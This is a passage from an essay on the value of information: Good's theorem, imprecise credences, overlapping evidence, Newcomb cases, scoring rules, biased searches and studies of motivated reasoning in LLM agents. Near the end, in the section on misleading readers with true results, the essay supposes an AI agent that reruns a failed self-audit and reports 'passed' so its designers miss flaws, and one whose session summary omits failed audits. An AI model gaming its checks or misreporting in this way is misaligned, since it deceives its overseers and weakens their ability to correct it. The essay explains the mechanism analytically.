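One rule for such agents, Γ-maximin, is to choose the act whose lowest possible expected value is highest. Suppose the agent can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", for a prize worth 1. The chance of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3, so she bets on "black or yellow".

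Now suppose she may first learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, she is choosing between red and black, and the chance of black could be zero, so she switches to "red or yellow". Accepting the information therefore gives her the same result as betting on "red or yellow" from the start. She now values that bet at 1/3 and the bet she would otherwise make at 2/3, so she would give up a good deal to avoid being told.

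Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), show that Good's theorem fails for imprecise credences under the plausible decision theories. They prefer theories that allow an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require her to. Γ-maximin does badly by this standard because it requires her to refuse the evidence in the urn case.

### Evidence that overlaps

Ahmed and Salow take another example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in sixty directions. Someone looking at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even, and each costs 60 cents. Before looking, she thinks each bet is worth 50 cents, so she buys neither.

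Suppose she looks, and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, so she now thinks the "even" bet is worth 67 cents. She buys it and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is. She can work this out in advance, so she shouldn't look.

She can't use the same reasoning after looking, because her eyesight isn't good enough for her to know exactly what her evidence is. If she knew that it was exactly "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand was at 53, since no other position gives her that evidence. But for all she can tell, the hand is at 54, and in that case her evidence would be "53, 54 or 55". The possible pieces of evidence overlap, so they don't form a partition.

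One objection is that people always know what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow answer that philosophers disagree about this, and that a principle as obvious as "look before you leap" shouldn't depend on the outcome of that dispute. Another objection is that a real observer would be most confident in the middle position. They reply that, with suitable prices, the example still works as long as she gives each neighbouring position a credence of more than a quarter.

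Whether she should look also depends on the bet. Pettigrew points out that looking at an unmarked clock is a good idea if the prize is for guessing which half of the dial the hand is in.

Other examples of overlapping evidence are easier to repair. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man's handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If you ask its colour, he will answer "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You may then take a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. You would refuse the gamble now, because it loses a third of a unit on average. But if you simply believe what he tells you, your credence in teal will rise to a half whatever he says, and you will take the gamble. The philosopher Nilanjan Das calls an inquiry *biased* if you know in advance that it will raise your credence in some claim regardless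 of what you find.

But if you know how the man chooses his words, you can condition on his having *said* "teal or ochre", and not just on its being true. He says it only when the handkerchief is ochre. You then refuse the gamble after that answer and take it after the other, so asking becomes worth a third of a unit. Miriam Schoenfield proved in 2017 that conditioning on having received the evidence is the best plan in general when evidence doesn't form a partition. You can follow her plan with the handkerchief because you can hear which words he used. Philosophers dispute whether anyone could follow it with the clock, since the observer can't tell exactly what she has seen.

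Evidence doesn't have to form a partition to be worth having. John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that the theorem still holds under three weaker conditions:

- Whatever the agent learns is true.
- If she learns something, she also learns that her evidence supports it.
- If two possible pieces of evidence overlap, one of them implies the other.

Suppose people who are awake can tell they are awake, while people who are dreaming can't tell whether they are awake or dreaming. These two pieces of evidence overlap, but the first implies the second, so the theorem holds. The clock example fails the last two conditions.

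Dorst and colleagues (2021) found that an agent should welcome the information before every possible decision exactly when a condition they call Total Trust holds. Suppose the agent is told only that her later self will expect at least 5 mm of rain in Santiago next May. Total Trust requires that she then expect at least 5 mm herself, and likewise for every other quantity and every threshold. The clock case violates this condition, because if the observer were told that her later self would be at least two-thirds confident that the position was even, she could be sure that it was odd.

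Evidence that might be false can still be worth seeking. In another of Pettigrew's examples, an investigator suspects three executives of fraud and can interview the chief executive's loyal assistant. If one of the other two is guilty, the assistant will name that person. If the chief executive is guilty, the assistant will blame the other two. If nobody could prosecute the chief executive anyway, the investigator loses nothing by being misled in that case, and in the other cases she learns who did it.

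### When looking is itself a clue

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has prepared two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Schwarz adds the option of looking inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor took this option into account.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and you value only the money. If you look in the opaque box, you will take both boxes, because that gets you another $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. She will probably have foreseen this, so people who look get an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. People who don't look and take only the opaque box get an average of 0.99 × $1 million, or $990,000.

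An *evidential* decision theorist evaluates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that she does it. She refuses to look, because looking would be very strong evidence that the box is empty. A *causal* decision theorist considers only what her act would cause. Whether the money is in the box is already settled, so she plans to take both boxes either way. Looking can't change her choice, so she has no reason to pay for it or to avoid it.

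Some decision theories evaluate an act by supposing that one does it. According to Pettigrew, Michael Nielsen proved in 2024 that, among these theories, only a certain family of causal theories never gives free information a negative value. But Nielsen's proof compares having the information with not having it, and leaves out what the act of getting it might reveal.

Schwarz describes a case in which this matters. If a predictor expected you to look out of the window, she put $1 in a black box and nothing in a white one. If she expected you not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you will become confident that she foresaw it and take the black box, which by your present credences is worth only 50 cents. So a causal decision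 theorist should also refuse to look. Whether it is raining makes no difference, but by looking you learn something about yourself as well as about the weather.

### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing "look before you leap" with a principle they call Conditionality. They say a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so freely.

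Suppose Ann is going to bet on heads or tails, and is then allowed to make her bet depend on whether it rains. She now has four options: bet on heads in any weather, bet on tails in any weather, bet on heads if it rains and tails if it doesn't, or bet on tails if it rains and heads if it doesn't. She already had the first two, so the best of the four must be at least as good as the best of those two. This argument requires only that she can rank her options consistently, not that she follows expected utility theory. Ann doesn't have to learn anything, because she could program a computer to check the weather and place the bet.

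Looking and then choosing is a good way to make an act depend on an answer only if, after looking, the agent will choose what she would have programmed in advance. The clock-watcher's bet depends on the position of the hand, but it is the wrong bet every time, so it is not the one she would have programmed. The cautious agent learns the answer to a question, but she too then chooses something she would not have programmed.

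Conditionality also makes sense of Newcomb's problem, although the problem falls outside Ahmed and Salow's framework, which assumes that an agent's acts aren't evidence about the state of the world. Suppose an evidential decision theorist could program a machine to look in the opaque box and then take one box or both. She would tell it to take only the opaque box whatever it found. If the predictor foresaw this, she would expect $990,000, the same as if nobody looked. If she looked herself, she would lose that money because she would then take both boxes.

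But the principle is less obvious than Ahmed and Salow claim. They call it a platitude because adding options can't make the best one worse, but that is true only if the new options don't change the value of the old ones. The follower in the two-firm example can make her output depend on the leader's in any way she likes, including not at all. Unless she can publicly commit to ignoring what he does, this freedom lowers her payoff by 7. One could say that she doesn't have it "freely", but then Conditionality needs the same kind of proviso as Good's theorem.

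Ye objects instead that Conditionality is too weak, on the grounds that someone who decides at once, without waiting for free information, still makes her act depend on the answer to some question, even if it is a trivial one such as whether a double-headed coin will land heads. This seems to misread the principle. Ahmed and Salow's wording covers *any* question whose answer the agent can freely use, so an agent who attends only to the trivial question has not followed it. Ye makes a stronger point that the principle gives no guidance on evidence that doesn't form a partition.

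Ye's own principle is that an agent should prefer more informative evidence if she is certain to follow the plan that looked best *before* she got it. One source is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first would produce the second. For example, a 90% reliable forecaster is more informative than an 80% reliable one, because reversing one in eight of the first forecaster's reports at random would make them 80% reliable. The principle applies to the clock, to the cautious agent and to most theories of imprecise credence. An agent who always sticks to her plans can look at the clock and then buy neither bet, as she had planned.

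### Which refusals show a defect

Ye's principle suggests a way to sort these cases. In some of them, the agent would no longer have any reason to refuse the information if she could privately decide, before learning anything, what to do after each result and be sure of sticking to it.

| Reason for refusing | Would a private resolution remove it? | Is there a defect in the agent? |
|---|---|---|
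| Knowing spoils an option, or hurts | No | No |
| Other people respond to what she knows | No | No |
| She may misjudge the evidence | Yes | Only if she does misjudge it |
| She will want something different later | Yes | Yes, her preferences conflict over time |
| She weighs risk, or has imprecise credences | Yes | Disputed |
| She can't tell exactly what she has observed | Yes | A limit of her senses; disputed whether also of her reasoning |
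| A predictor has foreseen whether she will look in the opaque box | Yes, if the predictor also foresees the resolution | Disputed |

In the top two rows, no change in the agent's reasoning would help. Resolving to enjoy the novel anyway won't bring back the reader's suspense, and the lucky farmer's neighbour has nothing to share even if he resolves to share. An agent with perfect judgment would refuse information in these cases for the same reasons as anyone else.

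Ann's case is harder to classify. Her refusal to watch the coin is sensible because she has good evidence that people like her make mistakes, though she may not have this defect herself. An agent that was certain to reason perfectly, and had good grounds for believing this, would have no reason to refuse.

The disputed cases depend largely on whether a rational agent sticks to her plans. Some philosophers think she should be *resolute*, doing what she earlier judged best even if she would now prefer something else. On this view, the cautious agent makes a mistake when she switches to lottery B, and she could have accepted the information safely if she had been more consistent. Others think she should be *sophisticated*, choosing by her present preferences at each point and treating her later choices as facts to plan around. On this view, she makes no mistake at any stage, and refusing the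 information is the best she can do. Ye takes no side, but says the disagreement may depend on whether an agent is a single person extended over time or a series of momentary selves with separate interests.

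## Learning for accuracy and learning for a decision

Dr Rao wants a test result because it may change the treatment, and Dr Brandt wants it because she wants to know what the patient has. The value-of-information theorem covers only Rao's reason. A matching theorem covers Brandt's, but it requires a measure of how close a credence is to the truth.

### Scoring a credence

A scoring rule gives a credence a penalty that depends on what turns out to be true. The best-known rule, the Brier score, squares the distance between the credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the patient is sick and 0 if he is healthy. A credence of 0.1 that he is sick gets a penalty of 0.01 if he is healthy and 0.81 if he is sick.

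*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) shows what goes wrong if we measure inaccuracy by plain distance, which is simpler than squaring it. Someone is about to draw a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour will be off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and by 1/3 on each of the others, a total of 4/3. A person with a credence of 0 in all three colours will be off by a total of only 1, whichever ball is drawn. By plain distance, the second person is more accurate, despite being certain that no colour will be drawn. If the distances are squared, the first person's total falls to 2/3 and the second's is still 1.

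The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that someone with any given credence expects a lower penalty from it than from any other. Suppose that Rao's credence in sickness is *p*, and she works out what penalty to expect from some credence *x*:

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on *x*, and the second is zero only if *x* equals *p*.

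The same equation gives the value of a test. If a result moves Rao's credence from 0.1 to a new figure, updating reduces her expected penalty, as calculated from her new credence, by the square of the change. For the test that is right 90% of the time, the gains are as follows.

| Result | Chance | Credence moves from 0.1 to | Gain for the treatment decision | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
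| Positive | 0.18 | 0.5 | 35 | 0.16 |
| Negative | 0.82 | about 0.012 | 0 | about 0.008 |
| Average | | | 6.3 | about 0.035 |

The negative result adds to the accuracy column because it moves Rao's credence, although it doesn't change what she does.

Graham Oddie proved the general theorem in 1997. As Pettigrew states it, an agent who conditionalises on evidence that forms a partition never expects learning to make her less accurate, on any strictly proper measure of accuracy. She expects it to make her more accurate if she gives any credence to a result that would change her credences. In *Epistemic values and the value of learning*, Myrvold (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from a requirement that the value someone places on states of belief be stable. He defends this requirement by appeal to coherence over time.

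The proof works like the one for decisions. An agent can always keep her old credence, just as she can always stick to the act she would have chosen without learning. But if every answer would leave the same act best, the information has no value for the decision. It still has value for accuracy if some answer would change her credence, because she would then no longer consider the old one best.

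As before, the gain is only on average. For healthy patients who test positive, Rao's penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.25. Pettigrew also explains how, given strict propriety, Rao can think 0.1 is the best credence to have and still think it better to learn something and change it. She thinks 0.1 is better than any other single number, but she can consistently prefer a plan to adopt 0.5 after a positive result and 0.012 after a negative one, because that plan isn't a single number.

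### When the reasons come apart

For the rare infection, where Rao's credence is 0.1%, the test has no value for her treatment decision, and its expected gain in Brier score is about 0.000007. Brandt should therefore take the test if doing so loses her no utility, but hardly any loss would be justified. If the test lowered her utility by one unit, she would have to value a full point of Brier score at more than 140,000 units to justify taking it.

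The two doctors also stop testing at different times. If Rao's first patient tests negative, a second test of the same kind can't change her decision, but it would still improve Brandt's expected score by about 0.001. Pettigrew observes that until an inquirer is certain of the answer, there is always some further evidence she would expect to improve her credences, though it may be unavailable or cost too much.

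Sometimes an agent expects looking to improve her accuracy but lead to a worse decision. Someone who faces the unmarked clock with equal credence in every position expects to improve her Brier score by looking, even though looking makes her sure to lose the bet on odd or even. Whether she should look then depends on how much practical benefit she would give up for accuracy. But the accuracy theorem can also fail when evidence overlaps. If she starts out nearly certain of one position, she expects looking to worsen her score.

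An inquirer who cares about accuracy also has to decide which questions matter. In Pettigrew's example, one inquiry would greatly improve your credences about the number of blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn, and another would slightly improve those about the fundamental nature of reality. You can prefer the second by giving propositions about reality more weight in the accuracy score. Those weights come from your interests, so accuracy alone doesn't determine even what Brandt is curious about.

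### Better for every purpose

The value of an experiment depends on the decision or the scoring rule, but some experiments are better than others for everyone. David Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever her options and goals, values the first at least as much as the second. He proved that this holds exactly when adding random noise to the first experiment's results would reproduce the second's, which is the condition in Ye's principle.

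The easy half of the proof is that a doctor with the better test can add the noise to its results and then act as she would have with the worse one, so she can't do worse with the better test. For Rao's first patient, the 80% test is worth 4.6 and the 90% test is worth 6.3. For the rare infection, both tests are worth nothing to her, which is consistent with the ordering because it requires only that the better test be worth at least as much as the worse one.

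Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked in this way. In an example from Levinstein, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team will win tonight. She can either find out who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or choose a source that has a 20% chance of revealing who will win and otherwise gives her no information. Suppose she can buy a bet that pays $1 if her team wins. If the bet costs 50 cents, knowing the pitcher is worth 12.5 cents to her, and the other source is worth 5 cents. If the bet costs 90 cents, knowing the pitcher is worthless because she wouldn't buy the bet even at a credence of 0.75. The other source is then worth 1 cent, because it gives her a 10% chance of learning that her team will win, in which case she gains 10 cents by buying the bet.

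For this pair too, the ranking depends on the scoring rule. Finding out who is pitching has the lower expected penalty under the Brier score, 0.1875 against 0.2. The other source does slightly better under the log score, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the credence in whatever turns out true.

### Not knowing what one will have to decide

Levinstein explains the pattern in these disagreements using a theorem that Mark Schervish published in 1989. Some choices are between two options, one better if a claim is true and the other better if it is false. Such a choice, like Rao's, has a threshold above which the agent should act as if the claim is true. It also has stakes, which are the combined losses from the two possible mistakes. Rao's stakes are 80 + 10, or 90.

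Now suppose that the agent has a credence in the claim but doesn't yet know what she will use it for. For each threshold *q*, let *m*(*q*) be how likely she is to face a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the stakes she would expect. If the claim is true, a credence of *x* will mislead her in every decision whose threshold is above *x*. If the claim is false, it will mislead her in every decision whose threshold is below *x*. Adding up the losses gives two penalties:

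- if the claim is true, the integral of (1 − *q*) × *m*(*q*) from *x* to 1
- if the claim is false, the integral of *q* × *m*(*q*) from 0 to *x*

Schervish proved that penalties of this form always form a proper scoring rule, and that the rule is strictly proper if she doesn't rule out any range of thresholds. He also showed that nearly every proper scoring rule can be written this way. If *m*(*q*) is 2 everywhere, the penalties are (1 − *x*)² and *x*², which is the Brier score.

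We can check this with Rao's test. Suppose she knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the stakes are 2. If the threshold is above 0.5 or below 0.012, the test is useless, because both results leave her credence on the same side of the threshold as before. Between those points, a graph of the test's value against the threshold is a triangle that peaks at 0.144 when the threshold is 0.1. The triangle's area is ½ × 0.488 × 0.144, or about 0.035, which equals the expected gain in Brier score.

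This also explains why the rare-infection test has a little value for accuracy. It can change any decision with a threshold between about 0.01% and 0.9%. Treatment isn't one of those decisions, but warning the patient's family might be.

The Brier score suits an agent who thinks all thresholds equally likely and equally important. The log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, and the spherical score to those near a half. Levinstein thinks something like the log score fits his credence that his house will burn down, up to a point. A credence of 1% would justify a lot of insurance and a credence of 0.01% would not, but he would live the same way whether it was one in a million or one in ten million. For rain he prefers something like the spherical score, because umbrellas and picnics mostly depend on whether rain is more likely than not. The choice of rule can make a large difference.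 By the Brier score, the test is worth about 5,000 times as much for Rao's first patient as for the rare infection, but by the log score only about 80 times as much.

So the less an agent knows about the decisions it will face, the more its reasons for learning resemble Brandt's. A program built to clear one fault has a use for facts about that fault, while a general assistant has some use for accuracy on almost any question because it may have to help with almost anything.

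Levinstein treats accuracy as a kind of summary of expected practical success. He thinks this leaves epistemic value nearly separate from practical value, because an agent can assess her credences without having any particular decision in mind. But her accuracy score still depends on which decisions she expects to face. She is much more likely to have to bet on rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, so the score gives rain far more weight. If she is certain that she will never face a decision whose threshold falls in some range, changes in her credence within that range are worth nothing to her. Levinstein also assumes that the agent places no value on her beliefs themselves, so the result doesn't cover a patient who dreads bad news.

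More importantly for honesty, the result concerns only the agent's *own* credences. Brandt would correct the chart that the laboratory's mix-up spoiled, even though the patient has recovered. Rao has a practical reason to correct it if she may treat him again, but not if she is about to move abroad, because someone else will then make the decisions that the correction might improve. Uncertainty about future decisions can therefore give an agent a reason to look widely and weigh what it finds impartially, but not to keep accurate records for other people.

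### Evidence nobody has a use for

For the purposes of his argument, Levinstein assumes that all value is ultimately practical. Epistemic instrumentalists make a similar claim about reasons for belief. They say evidence gives you a reason to believe something because believing what the evidence supports is a good way to get what you want, whether that is the truth itself or something the truth would help you do. W. V. Quine held a view like this, and described the theory of good belief as a branch of engineering. One attraction of instrumentalism is that it needs no separate kind of reason for belief, because it relies only on the reason people have to take the means to their ends, which almost everyone accepts.

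Thomas Kelly, in *Online Papers*, an annotated list of his work, calls this view popular but indefensible. He objected in 2003 that evidence gives people reason to believe things even on questions they don't care about. For example, a reader may want to enjoy a crime novel without knowing who the villain is. If a friend blurts out the name, she has an excellent reason to believe it, even though the belief serves none of her goals and frustrates one. If epistemic reasons came from her goals, she would have no reason to believe what she has just heard.

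An instrumentalist could reply that everyone has a general goal of believing truths, but this seems false. Hardly anyone wants to know about the sand in the Sahara, and the reader would rather have no opinion about the villain.

A better reply appeals to habits. People can't tell in advance which facts they will need, so a habit of believing what the evidence supports serves their goals overall, even if many of the resulting beliefs are useless. Schervish's theorem supports this reply, since an agent who leaves every decision open will value accuracy everywhere. But the reply doesn't explain why evidence still seems to count for or against an answer when someone is certain that the question will never matter to any of her decisions. The instrumentalist can say that this person has a reason to maintain the habit, but that is different from a reason to believe the particular claim.

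Other instrumentalists appeal to the goals of groups. A community needs members whose beliefs others can rely on, so a member has reason to respect evidence whether or not she cares about the question. This would explain why the reader's wishes make no difference, and why a doctor should correct a chart that she will never use again. But groups can have other goals. A sect may want its members to ignore evidence against its founder, and this doesn't seem to make the evidence any weaker for them.

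I think Kelly's objection succeeds against any version that derives a person's reasons from her own goals alone. It is weaker against the group version, but only because that version gives up the idea that an agent's own goal is enough. On either view, Rao can fall short of a standard of belief without getting less of anything she wants, so her goals won't reliably make her meet it.

Caring about accuracy for its own sake isn't enough either. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues against basing what people ought to believe on the value of their cognitive states, partly because this permits implausible trade-offs. Suppose a donor will fund a laboratory that would settle hundreds of medical questions, but only if Brandt can make herself believe that a sick patient is healthy. That false belief might make her beliefs more accurate overall, but honest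 epistemic practice rules it out because the evidence about the patient doesn't support it.

### Counting the windows

An honest inquirer still doesn't have to follow up everything. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* ("zetetic" means "related to inquiry"), imagines spending an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. To get the count right, she has to ignore most of what she could see and hear, and avoid drawing unrelated conclusions from what she already knows.

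Friedman thinks this reveals a conflict between two kinds of norm. One is that if you want to answer a question, you ought to do what is necessary to answer it. This requires the person counting to concentrate and forbids her to stop and learn other things. The other is that you may believe a claim if you have excellent evidence for it. This always permits her to form the beliefs she has to avoid while counting. She doesn't violate the second norm by not forming them, but Friedman considers both norms epistemic, so epistemology seems to permit and forbid the same act.

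In Pettigrew's version, the person counting windows is a glazier who hopes to win the contract to replace them. She overhears that Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west, and she remembers from a map that Park Avenue is parallel to it. She could work out which way Park Avenue runs, but that would take attention she needs for the windows, so she should keep counting. If she instead overhears someone describing a numb face, blurred vision and trouble walking, she should stop and work out what is wrong, even if she loses count.

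Pettigrew concludes that neither norm is true in general. Using an idea from Ian Hacking, he treats reasoning as another way of learning, because a real person isn't certain of everything that follows from what she knows. Working out the direction of Park Avenue therefore has an expected value and takes effort, just as running a test does, and the glazier should do whatever has the highest expected utility.

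This is a good account of how she should use her attention, but it doesn't settle what her evidence supports, because the direction of Park Avenue follows from what she knows whether or not she has time to work it out. Arianna Falbo argues in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* that norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical norms and not distinctively epistemic ones. If so, the conflict is an ordinary one between what a person has evidence for and what she has reason to do. Friedman would object that the norm of taking the means to an answer seems epistemic too, because following it is what makes someone a good inquirer. Kelly offers a way to accept both points. He describes good theoretical reasoning as a "hybrid virtue", which requires sensitivity to two very different kinds of reasons.

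An agent can therefore choose which questions to investigate based on its goal without being dishonest. The glazier counts windows because she wants the contract, but that doesn't make her count less reliable. It would be less reliable if she stopped as soon as she reached a number that suited her bid.

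## Searching for evidence that favours a conclusion

A glazier who counts only windows has narrowed her search. This leaves other questions open, but it doesn't affect her answer to the question she is asking. If she stops counting when she reaches a convenient total, she has biased her search towards that answer.

An observer can't always tell which of these is happening. Dr Rao has reason to repeat her test only after a positive result, so she double-checks only bad news. A doctor who wanted to find her patients healthy might order the same tests. The two doctors would differ in what they concluded from the results, or in what they told other people.

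### What the searcher herself can expect

Suppose a doctor would like to be more confident that her patient is healthy, whether or not he is. Her credence that he is sick is 0.1. The test has an 18% chance of raising it to 0.5 and an 82% chance of lowering it to about 0.0122, so her credence after the test will on average be

0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.0122 = 0.1

which is where she started. The proof of the value-of-information theorem relied on the same fact. It holds for any agent that conditionalises on evidence that forms a partition. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, calls it the martingale property, and explains that a person's present belief has to match her best estimate of her later one.

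She can make good news more likely by searching differently, but then the good news is weaker evidence. Suppose she repeats the test only after a positive result, and counts the patient as negative if either test is negative. If the two tests make their errors independently, a thousand patients divide as follows.

| Results | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test negative | 10 | 810 | 820 |
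| First test positive, second negative | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Both tests positive | 81 | 9 | 90 |

Her chance of a "negative" has gone up from 82% to 91%. But 19 of the 910 patients she counts as negative are sick, so a "negative" should now lower her credence only to 2.1%, whereas a single negative test would have lowered it to 1.2%. Two positive results should raise it to 90%. The average of these two possible credences, weighted by how likely each is, is still 10%.

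She can do slightly better if she only wants her confidence to reach some threshold. Suppose she is 50% confident of a claim and wants to be at least 90% confident. She could keep gathering evidence until she gets there and then stop. A single conclusive test would give her a 50% chance of success. Stopping at the right moment can raise this to at most five in nine, or about 56%, because any higher chance would push the average of her possible final credences above 50%. She can reach that maximum only if failing would leave her certain that the claim is false.

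### Misleading a reader with true results

The retesting rule is much more useful for persuading someone who doesn't know about it. If the next doctor reads "negative" on the chart and takes it for the result of a single test, he will put the chance of sickness at 1.2%, when the correct figure is 2.1%. His average credence that a patient is sick, across all patients including those whose charts say "positive", will be about 5.6%, though 10% are sick. Every test result was genuine, and the doctor who ran the tests can still reason correctly from all of them.

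The size of the error depends on the assumption that the tests' errors are independent. If the second test always repeated the first one's mistakes, retesting would change nothing and 1.2% would be right. If the errors are independent and the doctor keeps testing until she gets a negative, every sick patient will eventually test negative. A reported negative then carries no information, so a reader who knows the doctor's rule should keep their estimate at 10%.

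An agent that audits its own plans could do the same thing. In the earlier example, one plan in ten is flawed and the audit is right nine times in ten. If the agent reruns the audit whenever the first run finds a flaw, and reports "passed" if either run passes, it can report "passed" for 91% of its plans, and each pass will look more reassuring than it is. The agent loses no information by doing this, and it has a reason to if it wants approval more than it wants its designers to know about the flaws.

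The reader could also be the same agent later. Someone who doubts that she will stick to a plan could write down only the results that support it and count on forgetting the rest. An agent that works from a summary of its earlier session is in a similar position if the summary includes the audit the plan passed but omits the one it failed. The agent would then update its beliefs correctly, but on a misleading record.

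Knowing the rule protects a reader's average credence, but it doesn't fully protect her decisions. Suppose a drug company knows which patients are sick and wants Rao to treat as many people as possible. It announces that it will flag all 100 sick patients and 799 of the 900 healthy ones. A flagged patient then has a 100 in 899 chance of being sick, just above Rao's treatment threshold of one ninth. She treats all 899, although she would have treated nobody without the flags. By her own estimate she is no worse off, as the theorem guarantees, but she is hardly any better off. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion.

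### Fishing for compliments

In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow asks whether someone can bias a search in her own favour without forgetting anything or reasoning badly. Salow considers a person who wants to believe that her colleagues like her, whether or not they do. Derek Parfit thought something like such a search was possible, and suggested that people who want to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

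Salow thinks this is a mistake. A juror who has heard only the prosecution should keep an open mind, because she knew that it would present only incriminating facts. If those facts are no worse than she expected, they shouldn't change her opinion. Similarly, someone who picks up a creationist book hoping to lose confidence in evolution already expects it to contain some facts that are hard for evolution to explain. If they turn out easier to explain than she expected, she should become *more* confident of evolution. The person with the colleagues could ask a loyal friend to speak up if she is popular and otherwise say nothing, but then she would learn from his silence that she isn't.

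Salow admits that selective reading may still change what people believe, because they often fail to allow for how their evidence was selected. His claim is about what the evidence supports. He proves, given some idealising assumptions, that nobody can plan a biased search if the *access principle* is true, according to which a person's evidence always settles what is and isn't part of it.

Some philosophers reject the access principle, and their view seems to let someone arrange to get evidence that can raise her confidence in a conclusion but can't lower it. Suppose the person is 50% confident that she is popular. She asks her friend to paint a white wall red if she is, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. On their view, someone who sees a red wall in good light has the wall's colour as part of her evidence, while someone fooled by the lighting has no evidence either way and can't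 tell that she lacks it. Her credence that she is popular should therefore rise to 1 if she is and stay at 0.5 if she isn't, so she can expect an average of 0.75 with no risk of a fall.

Salow finds this absurd because the wall was going to look red in either case, so looking at it shouldn't reassure her. He concludes that the access principle is true. In a later paper, *Elusive Externalism*, he develops a different solution, on which the principle is false but a rational agent can never suspect that she is an exception to it. Presumably she then couldn't plan to exploit the exception.

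Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, accepts that such searches are possible if evidence can include facts about the outside world and agents should conditionalise. In his example, someone is 99% confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. She thinks there is a 0.5% chance that it is white under a red light and a 0.5% chance that it is ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it, but both can't be true. If she looks and sniffs, at most one of her senses will be fooled, and the other will rule out one of the two ways she could be wrong. Her credence will rise to at least about 99.5% whatever the wall is like.

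A search that is sure to raise her confidence is bad for her decisions. Suppose she can have either 99.25 cents for certain or a bet that pays $1 if the wall is red sandalwood. By her present credences the bet is worth only 99 cents, so she prefers the certain money, but after inspecting the wall she would take the bet. She should therefore choose before she looks. Even if Das is right, an agent that wants good decisions has a reason to avoid such a search, though a person who wants the belief for comfort may not mind.

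The painted wall is different, because looking at it can't lead to a worse choice. If the person is popular she learns the truth, and if she isn't she acts as she would have anyway. We can expect her confidence to rise, yet the information is still worth having. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that this combination is common. He says it can be rational to expect one's opinion to shift in a particular direction when it isn't obvious how to respond to some evidence. A critic asks in *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* why someone wouldn't sell a ticket for 49 cents now if she expected it to be worth less than that to her a moment later. One possible answer is that the ticket's value to her now depends on how likely it is to pay out, and a foreseeable change in her later valuation doesn't alter that.

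This dispute matters less for software than it might seem, because the trick with the wall works only if the agent can't tell what evidence it has received. A program that can reread the exact text of a test result knows what it received, even if it is unsure what the result means. If it ends up with a conclusion it favoured from the start, the cause is more likely to be forgetting, a failure to allow for selection, or the prior itself than an unusual kind of evidence.

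### Motivated reasoning in people

Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for reasoning towards a conclusion one wants rather than simply towards an accurate one. The distinction goes back to a 1990 paper by Ziva Kunda. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He et al., 2026) summarises four experiments on political opinion. In one, people read about an American energy law, and those told they would have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on the law than those who weren't told this. In another, people judged arguments about oil drilling and immigration by their party's stance, but only if they had read that the parties were polarised on the issue.

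Pate and colleagues gave ten language models the same material without assigning them a political identity. The models' answers didn't follow the human pattern, and none correlated strongly with the human results. Several models also declined to answer so often that comparison was impossible for some studies. This is fairly weak evidence that models reason impartially. Asking someone to justify her party affiliation works by reminding her of a loyalty, and a model without an assigned party may have no such loyalty. It could still favour conclusions it already treats as likely.

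### The same data under different labels

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested this by giving agents identical numbers under different labels. In a medical task, an agent received 20,000 invented patient records and had to say whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was COVID-19 vaccination, regular alcohol use, or "exposure X". An election task asked whether someone had manipulated a vote in the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country. A third task asked whether an invasion would succeed. The states involved were China and Taiwan, Turkey and Cyprus, or two unnamed states.

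The four agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and could write code and choose their own analyses. Each agent did every task under every label fifty times, over ten versions of the data, for 1,800 runs in all. Yang built the data so that the right answer was always yes, but an analysis that looked defensible could give a no.

He had also measured the agents' prior beliefs by repeatedly asking them which of two claims was more likely. All four thought that alcohol was more likely than vaccination to cause the cancer, that manipulation was more likely in Venezuela than in the United States, and that a Turkish success was more likely than a Chinese one.

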